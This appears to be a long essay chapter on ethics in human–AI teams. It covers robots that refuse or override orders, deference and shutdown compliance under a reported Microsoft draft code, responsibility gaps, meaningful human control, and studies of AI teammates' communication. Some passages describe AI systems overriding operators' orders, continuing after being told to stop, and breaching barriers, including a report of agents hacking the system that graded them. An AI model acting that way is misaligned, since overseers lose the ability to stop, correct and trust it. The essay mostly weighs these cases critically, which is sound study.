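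A robot teammate might refuse an order to stop. The need for a teammate that can act does little to justify such a refusal, because people can correct the robot's other mistakes only if they can stop it. However, stopping halfway through an amputation could kill the patient, so the team can decide beforehand what "stop" means, such as tightening the tourniquet, withdrawing the blade and waiting. If an operation has no safe stopping point, that is a reason to require a person's approval before the robot starts.

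### Declining and overriding

A machine can disobey someone by declining to do what they tell it to do, or by doing something they have forbidden. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a simple case of declining. A person carries a handheld robot between stacks of coloured tiles, and the robot places the tiles in a pattern. When the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack. The person can still place a black tile by hand.

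When an AI teammate declines an instruction, people are usually still free to find another way. They lose that choice if it acts against their instructions, as when the robot in the rubble keeps searching after a responder orders it out.

Declining an order can do harm. If the robot is the only rescuer small enough to reach a survivor, no one else can go in when it refuses. A robot may also be ordered to do nothing, such as to leave a wounded enemy to die, and if it is only allowed to decline orders, it cannot save that person.

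### The case for machines that refuse

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a component that would block any attack that violated the laws of war or the robot's rules of engagement. Lyons and colleagues report that most people in Arkin's 2009 survey thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, which protects against such orders being carried out, and an army whose machines never refuse would lose that protection. The language models in the die-roll experiments rarely refused instructions to cheat.

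A robot also needs a way to decide which orders to refuse. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions for accepting one. The robot has to know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its social role must oblige it to obey this person, and the act must not violate a moral or social norm. They wrote the last two conditions as a rule:

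obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to carry it out and does not have permission to leave it undone. An order from a superior creates the obligation. A possibility that the act will harm anyone, including the robot, creates the permission.

In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar detected nothing to stand on, so it declined and explained why. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked forward.

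The exchange worked because the robot's refusal prompted the person to supply a fact it lacked. But a promise was enough to change its answer, so a liar might have persuaded it to walk off the edge. The rule would also fail in a collapsing building because it doesn't weigh the harm of acting against the harm of doing nothing. Almost every act there might harm someone, so the robot would refuse almost every order, including an order to perform an amputation that the patient had requested.

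*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues) gives examples of robots that obey too readily. One follows a stranger who calls to it in the street. Another, asked by a builder for one more plank, tears a board off the neighbour's fence. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) separates two questions that these examples raise: whether a person has the authority to give an order, and whether the robot can and should carry it out.

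Briggs and colleagues also argue that a robot should refuse openly. Pretending to accept an order and then not carrying it out is deceptive, and people who discover it may stop trusting the robot. They cite evidence that even a request for clarification can badly influence people who hear it. If a soldier orders a robot to shoot a prisoner and the robot asks which one, the question implies that shooting a prisoner might be acceptable.

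An open refusal can also include an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) uses the example of a supervisor who tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot could express worry and refuse, or explain that the crate is too heavy to lift safely and offer to fetch a trolley.

### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog that refuses to step into the road when a car is coming shows what trainers call intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI teammates should have the same ability, because strict obedience limits what they can contribute. Mirsky wants them to consider the plan behind a command as well as whether to reject the command itself. For example, a guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing its user cannot manage, and suggest another route before turning.

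Mirsky and Stone's model of this process has five steps. If a responder ordered the rescue robot to bring a survivor out by the nearest stairwell, it would work like this:

1. Global objectives: the robot has a standing goal of keeping survivors alive.
2. Local objectives: it interprets the order as a request to get this survivor out quickly.
3. Plan recognition: it infers that the responder expects the stairwell to hold.
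4. Consistency check: its sensors show the stairwell shifting, so the plan conflicts with the standing goal.
5. Mediation: it suggests another route, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

The fifth step covers both suggesting a route, which leaves the responder in charge, and overriding the order, which does not. Mirsky's examples include both kinds of act. A robotic vacuum cleaner refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path, but a warehouse robot breaks through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Mirsky's account is also inconsistent about machines with very little autonomy. In the text, the user decides whether to accept a grammar checker's correction, but in a table of examples, a checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion, even though a lawyer might have had a good reason to dismiss it.

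*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the relationship as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Whether a follower should disobey depends partly on how often the leader's orders are bad. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders in a rescue are harmful. The robot recognises nine of them but also mistakes about 50 of the other 990 (5%) for harmful ones. About 50 of its 59 objections, or 85%, are then wrong.

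If the robot declines and a responder takes ten seconds to consider each objection, the team loses about ten minutes in total. That is a reasonable delay for avoiding nine harmful acts, provided the responder does not overrule the robot in those nine cases too. If the robot acts on its own judgment every time, it goes against about 50 good orders to prevent nine bad ones. The balance would be different under a commander who gave mostly criminal orders, so the figures are stronger evidence for letting the robot object than for letting it override orders.

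Mirsky accepts that researchers should begin with teams whose members fully share their goals, such as a guide robot and its user, before moving on to areas like law enforcement. Mirsky also accepts that researchers should define clearly when a machine may act alone, and that human designers should keep ultimate control. These limits exclude much of what makes a decision ethical. In the rubble, the conscious survivor wants to leave, but the commander may want the search to continue, as would the people nobody has found. A robot can't serve the team's shared goal when people disagree about what that goal is.

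Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey. If the machine can set aside an instruction for a good enough reason, a person could invent a reason to make it set aside its safety rules.

### The case for deference

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that, under the Code, AI should remain a tool that humans control. The models must respect any attempt to interrupt them, correct them or shut them down. They must not set their own goals, gain extra access, hide their actions from auditors, or continue working after their authorisation expires. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft, which it planned to revise after a public consultation and use from 2027.

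The main argument for deference is that machines make mistakes and people need to be able to correct them. A robot that wrongly believes it should keep searching will resist an order to stop just as firmly as one that is right, and the responder outside cannot tell whether it is right. If the robot always stops when ordered, its mistakes are at least limited. The argument holds even if the robot's judgment is usually better than the responder's, as long as its worst mistakes are much worse than an unnecessary stop.

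Recent incidents have raised this concern in practice. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, OpenAI agents hacked into the system that was grading them, although nobody had asked them to. Like Mirsky's warehouse robot, those agents broke through a barrier to get something done. People might approve of the robot's reason, but a machine that can break barriers in general could also do so for a bad reason.

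Deference has a moral downside because it gives more power to whoever controls the machine, including people who want to use it for harm. Microsoft addresses this with a list of absolute constraints that neither customers nor users can remove. These forbid help with persecution, terrorism and mass surveillance of civilians, among other things. Such a list can only cover wrongs that its writers anticipated.

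### How far refusal and deference are compatible

Microsoft's models would also refuse some orders. Digital Trends reports that a model must fail a task if completing it would break one of the Code's rules. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a test of whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. The table applies both approaches to the rescue robot.

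| What the robot does | Mirsky's intelligent disobedience | Microsoft's draft Code |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a harmful order and explains why | Supports it | Requires it if the order breaks one of the Code's rules |
| Warns of a danger and suggests another plan | Supports it | Compatible with it |
| Keeps searching after an order to stop | Could justify it in an emergency | Forbids it |
| Enters an area its operators have closed to it, to save someone | Could justify it in an emergency | Forbids it |

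The two approaches lead to the same result for most refusals, because a machine that declines to act can still obey every order to stop. They conflict when the machine would have to act to disobey.

People can remove even some of that conflict by authorising emergency actions beforehand. A guide dog sometimes goes beyond refusing a command and pulls its handler away from an obstacle. But the handler knows that the dog has learned to do this, so the dog is following a standing instruction over a momentary one. A rescue service could similarly authorise its robot to pull a responder out from under a falling slab. Mirsky's rule that designers keep ultimate control and Microsoft's rule that the Code outranks its users both allow this. The remaining disagreement concerns emergencies that nobody authorised the machine to handle, some of which will occur during rescues in rubble.

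Ranking instructions also does not settle who has the right to decide. Microsoft's draft puts the Code first, then the policies of the organisation that runs the model, then the user's instructions. If the rescue service were the organisation and the trapped survivor the user, the service's policy on amputation would outrank the survivor's refusal. A deferential robot would therefore need a separate rule protecting the survivor's right to refuse.

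InfoCom describes another test, in which a model has to stop a file transfer without undoing the steps it has already completed, because undoing them would mean making more changes after being told to stop. A robot told to stop during an amputation would still have to do something, such as tighten the tourniquet, so its designers could not simply copy the rule for files.

### The responsibility gap

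Nobody can give an order for every choice an autonomous machine makes, so it is less obvious who should answer for its actions than it might be with a robot that always obeyed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that continues to learn may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for this situation, in which it would be unfair to blame those people and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

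Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. Neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it out chose the target, and the programmers may have warned the army that it could make mistakes. The weapon made the choice, but no one can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow argued that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for each death.

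One reply is that deploying an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. We blame the owner of a dangerous dog who lets it loose near children, even though the owner did not choose whom it would bite. This argument works well against reckless people, but less well when a team tested its robot carefully and used it sensibly, and it still did something terrible. Nor is it always wrong for nobody to be blamed, since patients sometimes die in surgery without anyone being at fault. A gap in responsibility matters most when a machine does something that would clearly have been wrong if a person had done it.

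Another reply is that the law can assign liability without blame, for example by making the manufacturer pay for any damage. This would compensate a survivor whose leg the robot removed without asking. But the survivor is also owed a justification, and a company can pay without anyone explaining why the amputation was right.

In the rescue case, the gap may be narrower than it appears. If a robot amputates a conscious person's leg without consent, its designers cannot reasonably claim that the problem was unforeseeable. They knew the robot would encounter injured people and could have included a rule about consent. Participants in the drone experiment also assigned some responsibility to the AI's programmer and seller. But it is much harder to hold anyone responsible when the robot misclassifies an unusual sound and abandons a survivor as dead.

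### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, institutions often blame whoever was closest to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

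One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but they also had to take over without warning. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots.

Suppose triage software sends a stretcher to the wrong casualty after giving a medic with a veto four seconds to object. The record will show that a qualified person could have stopped it and did not. A fair investigation would establish whether the medic knew what the software was doing, had enough time to judge it, and had a practical way to intervene. If not, the people who designed the arrangement bear more responsibility than the medic.

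Machines that refuse orders can make this worse. In the example above, about 85% of the robot's objections were mistaken, so a sensible responder would overrule most of them. If one of the overruled objections turned out to be right, someone reading the log would see that the responder ignored a clear warning, but might not learn about the many false alarms. A rescue service should therefore keep a record of every objection, including the mistaken ones.

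### Meaningful human control

The concept of meaningful human control emerged from debates about autonomous weapons in the 2010s. Campaigners wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person technically approves an attack but has no real influence over it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the concept into a philosophical theory that sets two conditions for such control.

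Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. One can test this by changing a reason and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. If the trapped survivor withdraws consent, for instance, the robot should stop preparing to amputate.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and to recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. A responder who knows that the robot can miss buried people and accepts responsibility for the decision to send it in would help to meet this condition.

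A team can meet one condition and fail the other. The robot might respond perfectly to consent although nobody on the team understands how it chooses whom to rescue, or a well-informed commander might accept full responsibility for a robot that ignores consent. A human–autonomy team needs to meet both conditions because the survivor lacks a proper justification if nobody can explain a good decision, or if someone merely accepts the blame for a bad one.

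Neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions requires a person to approve each act, so their theory suits machines that work out of contact. The theory is less clear about whose reasons the robot should track. The commander may have reason to keep searching while the survivor has reason to leave at once. The team can use the conditions to show that a robot ignored everyone's reasons, but must still decide whose should prevail.

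### Approval at machine speed

Many organisations try to secure human control by requiring a person to approve each decision, but machines can make decisions faster than people can examine them. A person who needs 30 seconds to check a recommendation can check 120 in an hour. If a system produces 1,200 an hour, the person must either let 90% of them through unexamined or spend only three seconds on each. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that having a person present to authorise force is not enough for control.

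*Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* has the same difficulty. It recommends designing AI to "always foster maximum human control", but its own rescue case may leave no time for such control. The objection has at least three replies.

The team can slow a robot down by having it pause before any irreversible act and continue its other work in the meantime. Pausing before an amputation makes sense when the patient is stable, but it could be fatal when the patient is bleeding heavily.

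People can also exercise control in advance, by deciding where the robot may go, how long it may search and what it must never do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory supports this, since the robot can track people's reasons without consulting them each time. But the rules have to fit the situation, and a responder who wrote them last year may not have anticipated this building. Control in advance therefore works best when the task is narrow, the area is limited and someone reviews the rules often.

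The last reply is that a person can supervise the operation without checking every decision. A commander who sees that the robot has entered an unstable section can call it back without knowing why it turned left. This gives the commander real control over the operation as a whole, but very little over which survivor the robot picks up first. An organisation that relies on this kind of supervision shouldn't later claim that the commander approved that choice.

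If none of these replies works for a particular decision, the objection stands. The organisation then has to choose between openly leaving the decision to the machine and not using the machine for it, because adding a person who clicks "approve" every three seconds would only provide someone to blame.

### What governments and companies require

Official policies on lethal force mostly require human involvement, but they don't require a person to approve every attack. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders could meet that standard by judging when and where to use a weapon and letting it select targets within those limits. The department's ethical principles for AI, as *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* lists them, include traceability and governability. Traceability resembles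 the tracing condition, but knowing how a system reached a decision is not the same as having someone answer for it.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the Red Cross considers the human element indispensable for moral and legal accountability. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, but it arranged further talks and set no binding limits. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

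Microsoft has adopted the language of the weapons debate for AI in general. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the overriding aim of the company's September 2026 draft is for humans to retain meaningful control over AI. The draft forbids models to help with violence or making weapons, but Help Net Security reports that Microsoft acknowledges some authorised organisations, including those in national security, may need capabilities its ordinary settings do not allow. A person's say over a lethal decision could then depend on what Microsoft and such a customer agreed.

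## Communication between teammates

A responder can stop a rescue robot from making a mistake only if the responder knows what the robot is about to do. Communication, the second of the five requirements, has to get information to the team member who needs it in time to act on it. It also has to let anyone who thinks the team is going wrong say so and be heard.

Lyons and colleagues point out that sharing everything is inefficient, and that the timing of a machine teammate's message matters as much as its content. The machine also has to judge when it may interrupt. Suppose the robot detects that a wall is shifting. The responder directing it needs to know within seconds, while the medic outside needs to know only that the survivors may arrive early. If the robot sent them both every sensor reading, they could easily miss the warning.

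### Pushing and pulling

Team members push information when they offer it before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. The robot pushes if it reports the shifting wall unprompted, and the responder pulls by asking whether the route is still safe. Lyons and colleagues report that the best human teams ask fewer questions but still get the information they need. Pushing saves time and can supply facts that nobody would have thought to ask about, such as a survivor's refusal of an amputation, but the sender must know something about what the other members need.

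Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested a software pilot that worked with two people to fly a simulated drone, communicating by text chat. One person, the navigator, planned the route, and the other, the photographer, took pictures of 11 or 12 targets in each 40-minute mission. For each target, the navigator had to tell the pilot what was coming, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a speed and altitude, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

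Thirty teams flew five missions each. The pilot was the software in ten teams, an inexperienced person in another ten, and in the remaining ten an expert experimenter who followed a script for sharing and requesting information at the right time.

| Average | Software pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
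| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The difference in score between teams with the software pilot and teams with inexperienced pilots could be due to chance. But teams with the software pilot were less efficient at each target, and that efficiency depends heavily on good coordination.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the software pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it, though the evidence is clearer that they volunteered less. In the first mission, these teams also asked fewer questions about one another's status than teams with an inexperienced pilot (5.5 compared with 14.2). By the fifth mission, the teams with an inexperienced pilot had roughly halved their questions, perhaps because they had learned what to expect, while the teams with the software pilot asked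 as many as before.

The teams with an expert pilot asked the most questions in the first mission (17.9) and performed best, so asking questions is not a bad sign in itself. Communication probably explains only part of their lead, because their pilots were also more skilled.

The software had trouble understanding ordinary typed English, so participants had to follow a template when they wrote to it. It also stopped responding during four missions. People's expectations may have mattered too. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, every pilot was human but some teams believed their pilot was software. Those teams planned less and were less efficient at each target.

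Today's language models don't need a template, but they can still fail to get information from a silent teammate. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a task in which each team member has different clues about who caused a car crash. When one member goes quiet, the models name the right driver in only 20% of runs, although in small studies they generally compare well with people on the same tasks. A responder who stops answering the rescue robot may be busy, hurt or unhappy with the plan, and the robot needs to find out which before it does anything irreversible.

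### When the AI talks too much

A language model can easily write too much, unlike the software pilot's teams, which shared too little. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and GPT-4 with 37 all-student teams. Each team ranked 15 salvaged items by their usefulness for survival after a crash. GPT-4 sent about as many messages as a student did, but its messages were nearly three times as long, even though the researchers had told it to keep them short. It also repeated itself more and contributed less new information.

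Nia Nixon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a moral discussion (*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, July 2026). They randomly assigned students to one of 16 teams with two students and an AI, or one of 17 teams with three students. Each team discussed a mountain rescue dilemma by text chat for 18 minutes and received new information partway through. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, playing a fixed character called Clever Lamarr.

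The AI talked the most but added the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to one another than students in all-human teams, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt. The researchers had limited each of the AI's messages to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, so limiting message length is not enough to prevent an AI from dominating.

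The all-human teams had three students, while the teams with an AI had two, and smaller groups communicate differently even without an AI. Graffius (2026) raises this objection in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* and notes that measuring each student separately doesn't remove it. Comparing the teams with an AI to pairs of students without one, or three students with an AI to four without, would help separate the AI's effect from that of group size.

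Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, also points out that the researchers observed the AI's dominance but did not vary it. The AI may have made students feel less valued by talking so much, or it may have talked more in groups that were already quiet. The study also had no strong measure of whether the teams made good decisions.

Other evidence makes the result more plausible. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people in teams with an AI communicated less than people in all-human teams, and the AI communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial, students reported learning more from each other and considering everyone's ideas more fully when their teams had no AI.

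If teammates talk to each other less during a rescue, it could matter even if everything the AI says is true. For example, a trapped survivor might have told a medic an hour ago that she would rather die than lose her leg. The medic needs to tell the commander, and the commander needs to respond. If both are busy reading the robot's messages, they may never discuss her wish, which is the most important fact about the amputation.

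### Supportive and contrarian AI teammates

An AI's manner can change how people argue. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 university students to discuss whether a self-driving car should be programmed to put its passengers first, put pedestrians first or treat all lives equally. There were 31 groups of three students, 29 groups of two with a supportive AI, and 33 groups of two with a contrarian AI. Both AIs used GPT-5. The supportive one was warm and tried to build agreement, while the contrarian one questioned ideas and introduced other views.

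The researchers classified claims by whether they gave reasons and whether they acknowledged limits. In the rubble case, "amputate now" is a simple claim. "Amputate now, because the slab is moving" is grounded because it gives a reason. "Amputate now, because the slab is moving, unless she refuses" is also qualified because it acknowledges a limit.

Students with the supportive AI made more claims that were both grounded and qualified than students in all-human groups did. The contrarian AI modestly broadened the range of moral concerns students raised and kept competing values in the discussion. Both kinds of AI kept groups closer to the topic. But students' final decisions depended mainly on their initial views, and neither AI had much effect on those decisions.

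This result is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to improve a discussion without deciding its outcome, but better-argued claims do not necessarily lead to better decisions. The groups also had different numbers of humans, as in Nixon and colleagues' study. Jin and colleagues hid from the students that one member was an AI, so their experiment can't show how people respond to a teammate they know is a machine.

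The two studies also differed in how the AI took part. Jin and colleagues used an AI that checked the chat about every 25 seconds and replied only half the time, and they recommend limiting how many messages an AI may send in a row. Their results and Nixon and colleagues' results could both be right if an AI helps a discussion by speaking occasionally but harms it by speaking constantly. Nobody has tested this by varying how much the same AI says.

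### Keeping pace with people

An AI's timing can cause trouble even when it sends no messages. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver onion soup against the clock. The AI acted at its full speed in the first study, and the researchers slowed the same AI to the pace of human players in the second.

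Pairs of a person and an AI delivered fewer soups than two people or two AIs, whether the AI worked at full speed or more slowly. With the full-speed AI, the person did more than the AI at every stage of the work. With the slower AI, the partners divided the work more clearly. The AI concentrated on putting onions in the pot, and the person put soup on plates.

The researchers divided each mixed pair's average output by the average for whichever of the other two kinds of pair did better. A ratio above 1 would mean complementarity. The ratio rose from 0.13 with the fast AI to 0.75 with the slow one, but this overstates the improvement, because slowing the AI also removed the lead that pairs of AIs had in the first study. The AI had also trained only with partners as fast as itself, so a different AI might work better with a slower human.

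The experiment concerned actions rather than messages, but an AI that writes a paragraph while a medic is still typing a sentence could similarly crowd the medic out. In *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* (2026), an AI called Phoenix replied so slowly that groups of teachers with limited time talked to one another instead. Slow replies might be good for a discussion of rescue policy, but not if the AI has just detected a gas leak. A team could have its AI interrupt immediately for danger and hold its other comments until the people have spoken.

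### Giving reasons and admitting uncertainty

A verdict alone is of limited use in an ethical decision. If the robot says only "amputate", the responder can accept or reject the advice but can't correct it. If it says that the survivor will bleed to death within ten minutes, a medic who has just stopped the bleeding can tell the robot that this reason no longer applies. The survivor also deserves a justification, and the responder can't pass on reasons the robot didn't give.

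An AI should also separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. Better sensors could help the robot predict whether the slab will hold, but they can't determine how much danger to the first two survivors is acceptable for a chance of finding others.

An AI teammate can mislead people by calling a decision difficult. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes research in which chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same choice almost every time. They always put human safety ahead of protecting the environment, education or employment. A user who hears that a choice is very difficult may trust the chatbot to think carefully about it, without knowing that its answer hardly ever varies.

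An AI would be more useful if it said what would change its recommendation. In the triage example, a patient with a 12% chance of an emergency should go to hospital only if a missed emergency is more than about 7.3 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The AI could give the doctor both numbers and let the doctor and patient judge how the harms compare. If the chance could be anywhere from 8% to 16%, the threshold would range from 11.5 times at 8% to about 5.3 times at 16%. A doctor who considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad could then send the patient to hospital without knowing the exact probability. If the doctor considers it eight times as bad, the decision depends on where the probability falls in that range, so a further test might matter.

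This works less well for an amputation without consent, because someone who thinks the survivor's refusal is final would not accept overriding it, however many lives that would save. In that case, the AI should say plainly that its recommendation conflicts with the refusal.

### Dissent without taking over

A junior medic may hesitate to contradict a commander for fear of harming their career, but an AI has no career to protect. Lyons and colleagues suggest that machines could make people feel safer reporting uncomfortable information, because machines don't judge them. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one student thought an AI could challenge a group "with relatively little baggage", since its objections would not seem personal.

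But the students also thought an AI's judgments should carry less weight than a human teammate's, because an AI can't take responsibility for its suggestions. A commander might find it easy to listen to an AI's objection but also easy to dismiss it.

Teams may also accept an AI's view too readily. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) raises the possibility that people often accept an AI's contributions with little further discussion but are more likely to follow up on what another person says. The teachers who worked with Phoenix used it to confirm their rankings and break deadlocks. That is harmless when a group is ranking survival equipment, but when a group asks an AI to break a moral deadlock, the AI's values determine the outcome.

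One way to avoid this is to have the AI ask questions instead of taking a side. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of 17 student teams, included one AI teammate designed to ask what-if questions when a group agreed too quickly. It also asked about people the group had not mentioned, but it was not allowed to lecture or give final answers. If a team quickly decided to leave a building, a rescue robot designed this way might ask whether anyone could be deeper inside.

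An AI can also support a person who already disagrees. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers two ways to do this, making counterarguments and mediating. Mediation keeps the discussion centred on the person's objection. If the AI argues the case itself, a commander may debate the AI while the medic who raised the objection falls silent.

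Rules about taking turns can also help. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which several AI participants with different ethical outlooks joined students in a discussion moderated by another AI. Participants could offer ideas freely for 90 seconds, then took turns explaining their views and questioning one another. The 45 students' discussions lasted about 75 minutes, including the introduction. Rescuers in a collapsing building would have nowhere near that much time, but a rescue service could use the method beforehand to agree on its amputation policy.

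During the rescue, a team could require a person to answer any AI objection, even in just one sentence, before an irreversible act. This would give the objection some weight without giving the AI authority to stop the act. The rule should cover few decisions, because responders who have to answer constant false alarms will soon stop thinking about their answers.

### When explanation only persuades

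An explanation can make people follow an AI more without helping them tell when it is right. The earlier formula for a medic with an AI adviser illustrates this. It is 80 + 17*g* − 12*b*, where *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad advice that the medic accepts. The table uses invented values for *g* and *b*.

| | *g* | *b* | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 85.4% |
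| Explanation that mainly persuades | 0.8 | 0.7 | 85.2% |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 0.7 | 0.2 | 89.5% |

The persuasive explanation makes the medic accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and the team does slightly worse. The other explanation helps mostly because it leads the medic to reject bad advice. A developer who measured only how often medics followed the AI would choose the persuasive explanation.

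The evidence gives little reason to assume that explanations usually help. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites research in which agents that disclosed and explained more through non-verbal communication did not always improve decisions or increase trust. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people conformed more to an AI that gave reasons, and interviews suggested that the reasons led them to try to be more rational. Responding to reasons in this way can be sound when the argument is good, but it also makes bad arguments more effective.

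People's opinion of advice is also a poor guide to whether it changes what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

An explanation is more likely to help when it contains something a teammate can check. If the AI says that a slab is moving or that a survivor has agreed to an amputation, a responder can look at the slab or ask the survivor. A statement that the plan "respects the value of every life" gives the responder nothing to verify, and the AI could attach it to almost any recommendation.

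Explanations can also take too long. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 24 of the 30 seconds that participants had in the drone experiment. In an emergency, the AI should therefore start with the fact most likely to change the decision and give the rest only if someone asks.

A rescue service could test its AI's explanations in training exercises by sometimes including a false reason, such as a claim that a conscious survivor has consented when she has not. If responders go ahead without asking her, the explanation persuaded them but did not help them check the decision.

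## Shared mental models

Teammates need fewer messages and explanations when they know what to expect of one another. For example, a responder who knows that a rescue robot always pauses at a doorway to test the air for gas will wait, but one who doesn't may think the robot has broken down and order it forward.

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to explain and predict it. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990, to explain how expert teams can coordinate almost without talking. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, gave the knowledge four contents:

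- Equipment: what the team's tools can do and how they fail. For example, a heat sensor may miss someone under thick concrete.
- Task: the procedures, the constraints and the problems likely to arise.
- Team members: each member's skills, strengths, weaknesses and habits.
- Interaction: who has which role, who depends on whom, and who should tell whom what.

In a team's shared mental model, a rescue robot belongs under both equipment and team members. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human–AI collaboration, puts knowledge of how the AI works under equipment and knowledge of what it is good at under the team. People can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A responder may not know how the robot plans its route but know from experience that it does badly on stairs, and knowing about the stairs is more useful when deciding whether to overrule it.

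### What teammates don't have to share

Shared situation awareness is a common understanding of what is happening now, what it means and what may happen next. A mental model lasts longer and helps people interpret the situation. If a slab has moved two centimetres in the last minute, that movement is part of the situation, while the knowledge that such movement often comes before a collapse is part of a mental model. A responder without that knowledge could see the same reading as the robot and keep working. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) makes a similar point about military operations, where people and machines can interpret the same information differently.

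Teammates don't need to know everything the others know. A medic doesn't need to know how to read the robot's radar, but does need to know who can and when to ask. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) adds that members may even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

### Agreeing on something false

Similarity is how closely team members' mental models match one another, and accuracy is how well they match the facts. Suppose the responders and the robot's planning software both treat the heat sensor as able to detect any living person in a room. When the sensor finds nothing, the team moves on and leaves behind a survivor who is lying under concrete. The team coordinates perfectly, but because its members share the same mistaken assumption, no disagreement prompts anyone to check it.

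In an experiment reported in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh had participants manage disaster relief in a storm-struck city. One AI agent advised them where to put food, and another where to put a generator. Each agent also gave them a combined map of flooding and no-go areas. When the agents had compatible models, their maps were identical, but both were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. When the agents had incompatible models, they took turns supplying a wrong map, so participants could at least see from the conflict that something was wrong.

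### Measuring a shared mental model

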